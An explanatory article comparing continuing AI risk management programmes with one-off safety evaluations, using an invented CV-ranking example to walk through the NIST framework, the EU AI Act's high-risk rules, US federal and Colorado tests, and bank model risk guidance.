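# Required risk management programmes for AI systems, and how they differ from one-off safety evaluations

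## What a risk management programme is and how it differs from a safety evaluation

A risk management programme for an AI system is a continuing, documented process in which named people identify how the system could cause harm, judge how serious those harms could be, put controls in place and monitor the system in use. It begins when an organisation plans the system and ends when the organisation retires it. Some governments now require or encourage such programmes where AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. EU law calls this process a "risk management system".

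A safety evaluation is narrower than a risk management programme. It is a test or study that measures how a system behaves, what it can do or how often it errs, at a given time and under given conditions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, unveiled in July 2026. The platform uses exclusive data to grade the performance of AI models in selected areas. Such a grade is a typical evaluation result. A programme uses these results, usually many of them, but it also includes work that no test can do, such as deciding how much error is tolerable and who must act when the error grows.

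### The basic terms

In an invented example, an employer uses an AI system to rank the 50,000 job applications it receives each year. Among the applicants, 4,000 have a career gap, meaning months or years without a job, and 1,000 of them are qualified. Recruiters start at the top of the ranking and work down, so they may never read the CVs near the bottom.

The software company that built the system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it in its own work is the deployer. Both terms come from the EU's 2024 AI Act, and the European Commission's edition of *Article 3* gives the full definitions. An employer that built a ranking system for its own recruiters and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

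A hazard is a possible source of harm. Suppose the system learned from old hiring records in which people with unbroken careers did well, so it scores a career gap as a weakness. That learned pattern is the hazard, and the harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of an interview. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. The pattern does little damage if recruiters read every CV and use the ranking only to sort the pile, but a lot if they stop after the first page of names.

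NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk a little more widely, to include good consequences as well as bad, although most of the framework deals with the bad ones. Both definitions assume that someone can estimate a probability. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that nobody can do this for certain AI technologies, because both the likelihood and the impact of the bad outcomes are incalculable, and that "risk" is then the wrong word for deep uncertainty. This objection has more force against systems with novel abilities and no record of use than against the CV system, where the employer can count applicants, career gaps and interviews.

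A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. The provider could remove employment dates from the data that the system reads. The employer could instruct recruiters to read every CV with a gap, whatever its rank. Neither is certain to work, because the system may infer a gap from other details and busy recruiters skip steps. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) warns in its definition of a control, reproduced in the entry *Control* from the EU's railway agency (ERA), that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The risk left once the controls are in place is the residual risk, which an organisation has to accept or refuse.

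### Six points of difference

| | Safety evaluation | Risk management programme |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the system perform under these conditions? | Is the risk of using it acceptable, and what will keep it so? |
| Timing | On a particular date, often before release | From planning to retirement |
| What is under examination | Often the model alone, on test data | The system with its users, its setting and the people it affects |
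| Owner of the result | The testers, who report it | A named person who answers for the risk |
| Decision that follows | None automatically | Release, restrict, repair or withdraw |
| When conditions change | The result still describes the old conditions | The organisation reassesses and acts |

An evaluator of the CV system might measure its error rate as how often it ranks a qualified applicant with a career gap below the point where recruiters stop reading. Test data cannot determine whether the employer should accept that rate. NIST's framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. It leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where laws and industry rules have not done so. NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the problem of setting a tolerance remains unsolved.

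Programmes and evaluations differ in timing less than it may seem, because an organisation can repeat an evaluation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out the framework's components, calls for tests before deployment and regularly during operation. But each result describes the system only at the time of the test, and deciding when to test again and funding that test are part of the programme.

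Whether the evaluator examines the model or the whole system matters more. The model is the trained component that turns a CV into a score; the system adds the surrounding software, the data feed and the screen that recruiters see. Testing the model alone is simpler and easier to repeat. But NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, and that a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer did not consider. A provider could honestly report a good test result to an employer whose recruiters read far less of the list than the provider assumed. Recruiters working without software also pass over people with career gaps, so a test of the software alone cannot show whether it has made things worse. NIST asks for a human baseline in such cases but acknowledges that one is hard to construct, because AI systems and people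 do tasks differently.

An outside laboratory's involvement in an evaluation can end when it delivers its report, but a programme needs someone inside the organisation who is responsible for what happens next. NIST places responsibility for decisions about risk with executive leadership. Those decisions include recalibrating the system, reducing its impact or taking it out of use. Once the organisation understands the setting and the people affected, it also makes a first go/no-go decision on whether to design or deploy the system at all, which can come before there is anything to test. The employer in the example might conclude at that point that it should not rank applicants by machine.

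Conditions usually change in ordinary ways. The provider ships a new version, the employer starts hiring for a different kind of post, or regional layoffs put many more people with career gaps into the applicant pool. The earlier evaluation was accurate, but it no longer describes the current situation. NIST (2026) also makes a theoretical case for continuous monitoring and updating in security, announcing a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Changes in who applies for jobs are a reason to monitor even without such a proof, and someone must be responsible for noticing them.

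Outsiders can find it hard to tell a risk management programme from a series of safety evaluations. A company that runs the same test every month does not have a programme unless somebody must act on a bad score. Other organisations have the opposite problem, with policies, risk owners and review dates but no measurements.

### From product safety and banking to ISO 31000

Manufacturers of machines and medical devices worked this way long before AI. They list how a product could injure someone, remove the dangers they can through design, guard against others and warn the user about the rest. The AI Act keeps much of the vocabulary of product law, including "hazard", "residual risk" and "conformity assessment". A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before a system is sold or used, that it meets the legal requirements.

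Fry describes a related approach to food safety in the EU's rules for meat. Farmers and abattoirs must share information about risks with each other, and a sign of risk in one animal or carcass leads to further examination. Fry suggests that regulators may have adopted this approach because of the mad cow disease scandal. Inspecting a single carcass is comparable to a safety evaluation, and it protects the public because standing rules determine what happens after a bad finding.

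Bank supervisors place more emphasis on dividing responsibilities. Australia's financial regulator adopted a risk-based approach in 1999. Its model has "three lines of defence": business managers who are responsible for the risks they take, specialists who challenge them, and independent reviewers who check each year whether the firm has followed its own framework. US supervisors wrote separate guidance on the statistical models banks rely on.

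The phrase "risk-based" covers two different activities. One is a regulator's method of choosing its targets. This became popular in 1990s Britain, where, by Fry's account, policy makers wanted to direct limited resources to the places that most needed them and reduce the burden on industry elsewhere. The other is risk management, in which the regulated organisation manages its own risks. AI laws tend to combine the two. Legislators single out the uses that deserve strict duties, then require the organisations behind those uses to run a risk management programme. Fry's survey also found no single agreed set of practices behind the "risk-based" label, even among EU countries that apply the same food rules, so an organisation can tell little from the label alone about what it will have to do.

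ISO gave the internal work a common form in ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, which it first published in 2009 and which had an Australian and New Zealand standard as its forerunner. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), gives guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. The organisation first sets the scope, context and criteria, so it decides how much risk is too much before it looks at the results. It then assesses risks by identifying them, analysing them and comparing them with the criteria, and treats those that need treatment. The process also includes monitoring, review, recording, reporting and consultation with the people concerned. A safety evaluation of an AI system would mostly supply material for the analysis, which is one part of the assessment step.

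ISO is preparing a third edition of *Risk management* (2026). The committee draft entered consultation in January 2026, and the comment period has closed.

### The NIST framework and its four functions

NIST defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", a definition it took from ISO 31000. It released its AI framework on 26 January 2023, after the US Congress called for one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

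Governing sets up the conditions for everything else. The organisation writes its policies, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, assigns roles, trains staff and plans how it will retire a system safely. Mapping establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect would be. At this stage, the employer with the CV system would ideally learn that some applicants have career gaps and that its recruiters seldom reach the bottom of the list.

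Most evaluation belongs to the measure function. NIST asks organisations to choose metrics for the most significant risks first, to test under conditions similar to actual use, and to bring in assessors who did not build the system. It also asks them to record the risks they will not or cannot measure. Without that record, readers who see only test results cannot tell what the testers left out. Under the manage function, organisations act on the findings by ranking the risks, responding to them and checking whether the response worked.

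Governing applies throughout the other three functions. NIST sets no order for those three, although it expects most users to begin with mapping. It stresses that the listed actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may select some categories and leave out others. This flexibility makes the framework usable for small firms, but it also means that two organisations can both claim to follow the framework while doing very different amounts of work.

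Version 1.0 is still current as of early December 2026, but a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that a revision is in progress. One reason is the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, as NIST explains, directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 text has a governance category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the change will affect the functions themselves. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028. A minor revision will be numbered 1.1, and a major one will get a new first number. The agency has also added to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a technology or a sector. It issued one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

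### Voluntary frameworks, supervisory guidance and binding duties

The NIST framework is voluntary. A company that ignores it breaks no rule of NIST's, and NIST does not inspect those that adopt it.

Supervisory guidance comes from an authority that already oversees the organisation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks, and the OCC (2026) framework sets out how its examiners should evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Testing is one of the framework's sixteen components, which also include performance monitoring, governance, supplier risk and internal audit. The guidance is not a statute, but a bank has good reason to follow it because examiners will use it to judge the bank.

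Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition of *Article 9*, legally requires a risk management system for every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, but not for other AI systems. The risk management system must run as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the AI system's life. Testing is also required, and one stated purpose is to identify the most suitable risk management measures. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the start of the high-risk duties but keeps the requirement for a programme.

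## How laws decide which uses of AI are high-risk

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk mostly based on what the system is for. An employer could use the same language model to draft memos and to rank job applicants. A clumsy memo takes a few minutes to edit, but a bad ranking can keep a qualified person from getting an interview.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw a similar contrast between two uses of an automated border gate. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip only confirms who the holder is and falls outside the high-risk class. If the gate also looks for that face in a criminal database, it becomes a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk. Purpose can also decide whether a technology is legal. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions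 at work unless they are used for medical or safety reasons, in which case it classes them as high-risk.

Concentrating duties on certain uses also limits the burden of regulation. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as a balance between the harm a system could do, the value of its purpose and the burden of regulating it. On their reading, the legislature left the lowest-risk class alone because the burden of duties there would outweigh the benefit.

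### Two routes into the EU's high-risk class

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk as part of a regulated product or because of its use. For the product route, the amended Article 6 sets two conditions, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text. The AI system must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

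The July 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Components that serve only convenience, user assistance, performance or non-safety quality control do not qualify. According to recital 7, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislature made the change because the old definition was unclear and risked covering more systems than the risk-based approach justified.

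In a hospital infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, a feature that stops the pump when it detects air in the line meets the definition, but one that dims the screen at night does not. A feature that adjusts the flow is a harder case if the provider sells it as an efficiency aid. Under Article 6(1b), a component qualifies if its malfunction would endanger health, whatever the provider calls it.

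The CV-ranking system is not part of any such product, so it can be high-risk only through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if the annex lists its particular use. In lending, for example, the annex lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of people but not systems that assess companies from their balance sheets.

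Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, so adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class. Other EU or national law may still forbid a high-risk use.

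The duties have not started. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

### The exemptions and the profiling rule

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article describes four kinds of task, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

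- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each child is applying for
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as flagging contradictions in a written decision
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, as long as the software does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review
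- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim.

The European Commission reads all four narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders performs a procedural task, but software that scores the same documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement and does not qualify. A system that recommends an outcome does more than prepare for a decision. Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into modules that look harmless individually. If the modules together influence a decision about a person, they count as one system, and the same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions.

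A system that profiles people does not qualify for an exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve a judgement or prediction. A customs system that scores the risk of a shipment does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

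The profiling rule also protects people other than job applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a recruitment tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, which could qualify it for the exemption for detecting patterns. But the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so it isn't exempt. Most software that helps make decisions about people evaluates them, so the rule probably leaves few systems exempt in areas such as hiring and credit.

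A provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. National market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on applying these rules, with practical examples. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the final version is due by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects them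 to shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027.

### Changing the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, or modify existing ones, by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk must at least equal that of the uses already on the list. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for making this comparison. Several concern the system's purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, how autonomously it acts and whether a human can override it. Others concern the harm, including whether it has already happened, how intense it could be and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group.

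The criteria also cover the position of the people affected, which supports classing the CV system as high-risk. Applicants depend on the outcome because they cannot realistically opt out of the ranking and still compete for the job. The employer also holds more power, since it knows far more about the job and the selection than they do. The European Commission cites this imbalance as a reason for treating recruitment systems as high-risk. The result is also hard to reverse, because the employer may have filled the post by the time anyone notices a mistake. A film recommendation differs on all of these points, because the viewer can ignore it and choose another film.

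Two further criteria can count against listing a use: the size and likelihood of the system's benefits, and whether existing EU law already offers effective redress or prevention. Article 7 assigns no weights to the criteria, so two careful officials could apply them to the same system and disagree.

The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It can also change the Article 6(3) exemptions, provided this does not lower protection, and it must review the list every year.

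### The US federal test

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told US federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to education, housing, credit or employment, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic government assets. High-impact uses must follow minimum risk management practices, although limited pilots are exempt.

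Agencies must also presume that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions in any of fifteen categories. These include patient diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, eligibility for benefits, and hiring for federal jobs, including pre-employment screening. A use outside the list can still meet the definition. An agency official can rebut the presumption, but must send written documentation to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must then publish a summary of the determination as far as the law allows, and the Chief AI Officer can reopen it at any time.

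As in the EU, AI can fall into the stricter class even when a human oversees it. But the "principal basis" test makes classification depend partly on how much people rely on the AI's output. Vought notes that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the presumed categories and still not be high-impact, because the decision does not rest mainly on its output. Two agencies could therefore correctly classify the same software differently.

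### Colorado's test

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to private businesses. The governor signed it in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it. It mostly requires notices, explanations and human review. It does not require a risk management programme, but it is a useful comparison because legislators defined its scope in yet another way.

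Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A consequential decision concerns access to education, employment, financial services, insurance, healthcare or essential government services, or terms bad enough to limit that access. An output materially influences the decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people.

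That is a lower threshold than "principal basis", since a score could be one factor among many and still change who gets the job. The statute excludes spell-checkers, administrative tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, language systems that only provide information or generate text that does not determine a decision, and certain uses in fraud prevention and cybersecurity. The state's attorney general may further define "materially influence" by regulation.

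### Two systems under the three tests

| | EU AI Act | M-25-21 (federal agencies) | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking system | High-risk | Presumed high-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for hiring | Covered if the ranking affects who is hired |
| Office assistant that drafts memos | Depends on how the provider presents it | Not high-impact in ordinary drafting | Not covered |
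| The same assistant when a recruiter ranks applicants with it | High-risk use; the employer may take on the provider's duties | Same test as the CV-ranking system | Covered use; the developer may fall outside if it did not know |

The CV-ranking system is clearly high-risk under European law. Annex III includes recruitment, and the European Commission gives CV ranking as an example of a high-risk use, even where recruiters can override the result. The provider cannot claim an exemption, because ranking applicants by likely suitability involves evaluating them from their personal data.

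If the employer's recruiters instead read all 50,000 CVs and use the ranking only to sort the pile, the European classification stays the same because it depends on the system's intended purpose. A federal agency that did this could argue that the ranking was no longer a principal basis for its decisions. A Colorado employer could argue that the ranking no longer affected the outcome, though that would be harder to show, since people may judge the first CV they read differently from the last. The American tests follow the actual danger more closely, but a provider can apply the European test before sale, without knowing how each customer's recruiters will behave.

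In the United States, using the office assistant to draft a memo falls outside both tests. In Europe, its classification depends on the provider's own documents. If these present the assistant as suitable for almost any use and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The assistant would then be high-risk even for a customer who only drafts memos. Forbidding use in recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this if the advertising showed a manager comparing candidates.

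If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, but an employer sets up the assistant to rank applicants anyway, responsibility can shift to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into a chat window has changed the intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Under Colorado's statute, a company that markets a general tool is not a "developer" if someone later builds it into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge, whereas in Europe a provider can be responsible for a use that was only foreseeable.

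### Lists age

Legislators can list only the uses they know about. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. In 2026 they amended the Act to ban systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, citing technological and social developments since its adoption.

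Annual reviews and delegated acts partly answer this objection. They allow the Commission to list a new kind of hiring tool fairly quickly, but listing a dangerous use outside the eight areas would require ordinary legislation. The federal memorandum handles new uses better because its general definition applies even to uses outside its fifteen categories. But each agency then has to judge unlisted uses for itself, and it may judge in its own favour.

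Lists of single decisions can also miss harm that builds up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the total effect is serious. The probability of harm also depends on whether it is calculated for each decision or for all decisions over a period. In the CV example, 1,000 of the 50,000 applicants are qualified and have a career gap. Even if the system wrongly passed over all of them, the chance of this happening to a given application would be only 2%, while the chance of it happening to at least one person during the year would be 100%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low number will quote the 2%.

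### Organisations classify themselves

Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". A provider could also define a harm's probability as how often the harm appears in its records. It would then have a reason to keep few records, because an unrecorded harm would get a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that a provider cannot rely on a convenient one alone.

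They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach. The usual formula multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results, so a terrible but very unlikely harm can count as a small risk. A severity-first regulator first assesses how bad the harm would be, and considers probability only for uses above a severity threshold. On this view, Annex III lists the severe uses, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to do harm.

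The Commission's draft leaves providers less freedom than that, because it allows no separate assessment of whether the risk is significant. The only test is whether the system fits one of the four exemptions. If the final version keeps this reading, providers will have no probability estimate to manipulate at this stage. They could still slant their description of the system, for instance by calling a score "supplementary information" or a shortlist "document organisation".

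Registration and documentation help the authorities catch misclassification only when a provider admits that its system falls under Annex III and then claims an exemption. A provider that decides its product was never on the list has nothing to register under this rule. An authority would have to find the product some other way, perhaps through a complaint from an applicant, who may not know that software ranked her. Nobody knows yet how common misclassification will be, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

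Alternatively, an authority could classify every system before sale. That would remove the conflict of interest but delay a very large number of harmless products. Random checks of unregistered products seem a less burdensome remedy, if the authorities have enough staff to carry them out.

### Regulating uses or models

General-purpose systems fit awkwardly into lists of uses, so a law could attach the duties to the underlying model instead. A defect in a widely used model can reappear in thousands of products, and often only the company that trained the model can correct it at the source. Some harms also arise outside the listed uses. Gasiola and colleagues mention the use of AI to create a bioweapon as a harm whose probability is especially hard to measure, and no provider would name that use as an intended purpose.

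When an employer uses an AI model to rank CVs, the model's developer cannot know that the employer's recruiters stop reading halfway down the list. Nor can it decide how many missed applicants are acceptable, or tell the recruiters to read further. Duties on the model alone would therefore do little to fix the problem, and strict duties on every capable model would also burden people who only want to write a memo. The case for regulating uses is strongest where the harm arises from the setting, as in hiring, while regulating models makes most sense when a capability is dangerous almost regardless of who uses it.

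The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, with separate duties for each. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, the systems that a company builds on its own model. If the provider of the CV system built it on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model, while a national authority would supervise the CV system and the employer that uses it.

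## Who is responsible for the programme and who checks it

Once a law classes the CV-ranking system as high-risk, people at the provider and the employer must carry out the risk management it requires. The head of recruitment wants to fill posts quickly, and the provider's developers want to ship the next version. The programme needs their knowledge, but it also needs someone who loses nothing by finding a fault and someone senior enough to reject the system.

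Banks have the longest experience of dividing the work this way. They rely on statistical models to approve loans and value securities, and in April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, meaning checks that a model performs as expected. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, also covered how banks develop, use and govern models, which is roughly the step from evaluation to programme. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. Its version is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

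### Inventory, policy and owner

The work begins with an inventory, because nobody can review a system that head office does not know about. Under the 2011 guidance, one party in the bank keeps a list of all models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. A single list also helps reviewers find weaknesses that systems share. If the employer also bought a promotion tool built on the same underlying model as the CV system, one defect could harm both applicants and current staff.

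A written policy sets the rules before anyone has a reason to defend a poor result. The FDIC expects it to include accuracy targets, limits on acceptable discrepancies and a procedure for when a model exceeds those limits. The policy also covers how often to validate models and how to choose vendors. The board or its delegates review it every year.

Each model then needs an owner, who is responsible for how it performs and how staff use it. The owner normally comes from the business unit that benefits from the model. For the CV system, that would be the head of recruitment rather than the head of IT, because much of the harm depends on how far down the list recruiters read.

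However, owners make poor judges of their own models. The FDIC warns that users seldom challenge a result that favours them, and may think a model is low-risk because its results look good for the institution. Recruiters would see strong candidates at the top of the ranking every week, but rarely the qualified people near the bottom.

### The reviewer and the board

The guidance therefore relies on "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally not help build the model, use it or have a stake in its approval, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need the technical skill to analyse the model and enough knowledge of the business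 to understand how it is used. They also need authority, rank or backing from senior managers so that the bank acts on their findings.

A junior analyst who reports to the head of recruitment would lack the right incentives and enough influence, however good the analysis. An outside consultant might be more independent but would have less power to get problems fixed. Banks may hire outsiders for this work, but the FDIC expects someone inside the bank to understand their results and make sure managers deal with the problems.

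Validators can be independent without being in a separate department. Developers can do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviews it critically and adds further checks. The FDIC judges independence by actions and outcomes, and suggests that a history of changes made because of validation is evidence that the validators have influence.

Validation has three core elements. Reviewers check whether the design makes sense and the data suit the purpose, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what happened. That comparison is difficult in hiring because the employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have.

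If reviewers find significant deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. Risk control staff should have the authority to restrict a model. They can also grant temporary exceptions to the normal validation procedure, but other controls, such as a deadline for completing the validation, should limit that power.

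The board of directors is ultimately responsible for keeping model risk within its tolerance. Senior managers run the framework for the board, act on findings and report back. Internal auditors check whether owners and reviewers have done their jobs, but don't repeat the validation. At the employer, a senior committee would read the reviewer's estimate of how many qualified applicants with career gaps the ranking still hides with controls in place. The committee could accept that residual risk, pay recruiters to read further down the ranking or refuse to use the system.

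### What the 2026 guidance keeps and drops

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring, documentation and checks on vendors' models, but is looser about who must do what and when.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | A guiding principle | Kept, with expertise, independence and influence |
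| Periodic review | Each model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Board and senior managers | Set out duties for both | Sets out no duties for either |
| Restricting a model | Control staff should have the authority | Reviewers need enough influence to bring about change |
| Inventory | Banks should maintain one | Common industry practice |
| Consequences considered | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |

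The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

One reasonable argument for flexibility is that fully reviewing a minor model every year takes validators away from the models that could do real damage. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require annual validation. But an examiner can easily check whether a bank has met an annual deadline, and would find it much harder to show that the bank has misjudged how much review a model needs. The removal of duties for boards seems a greater loss, because the new text does not specify who accepts the remaining risk.

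A footnote to SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to find suitable controls through their own governance. The guidance would therefore probably not cover a language model that a bank used to rank job applicants, but it could cover an older kind of statistical scoring model.

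The OCC's November framework for examiners partly fills that gap, because it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. However, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published similar material, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

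Bank guidance is a good model for internal organisation, but it doesn't help much in deciding whose harm counts, because both versions define model risk mainly by the consequences for the bank. If a qualified job applicant never gets an interview, for example, the applicant is harmed, but the mistake may cost the bank almost nothing.

### Officers and reviewers in US federal agencies

M-25-21 focuses more on effects on the public and assigns the work to specific officials. It requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer, who maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses and oversees risk management. Most agencies must update the inventory every year and publish a version of it. The largest agencies also need an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Its members include specialists in law, privacy, civil rights, data and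 security.

Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. An agency reviewer who took no part in developing the system checks the assessment for gaps. The agency must add any comments to the assessment and show them to the person who accepts the risk, who must then sign. Vought wants the signer to be at the lowest appropriate level of the agency, preferably with responsibility for the results of the work.

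The signature prevents officials from claiming that nobody made the decision. But the memorandum gives the reviewer no veto, and the official who signs may be the one who most wants the system. The Chief AI Officer also has mixed incentives, because the same person promotes AI adoption, oversees compliance and can waive the minimum practices.

The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement only after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency also publishes a summary where the law allows. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver or pilot exemption, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

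### Quality management under the EU AI Act

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. These cover design, testing, data, record-keeping, incident reports and contact with authorities. The quality management system must also include the risk management system required by Article 9. Providers must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but Article 17 does not explicitly require the kind of independent internal reviewer that SR 11-7 describes.

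The employer in the example has no duty under Article 17 because it is a deployer. Under Article 26 it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider could therefore have an excellent quality management system while nobody at the employer has the job of challenging how recruiters use the ranking.

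The European standard EN 18286:2026 now describes how to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, presents it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews such standards before citing them in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has cited EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

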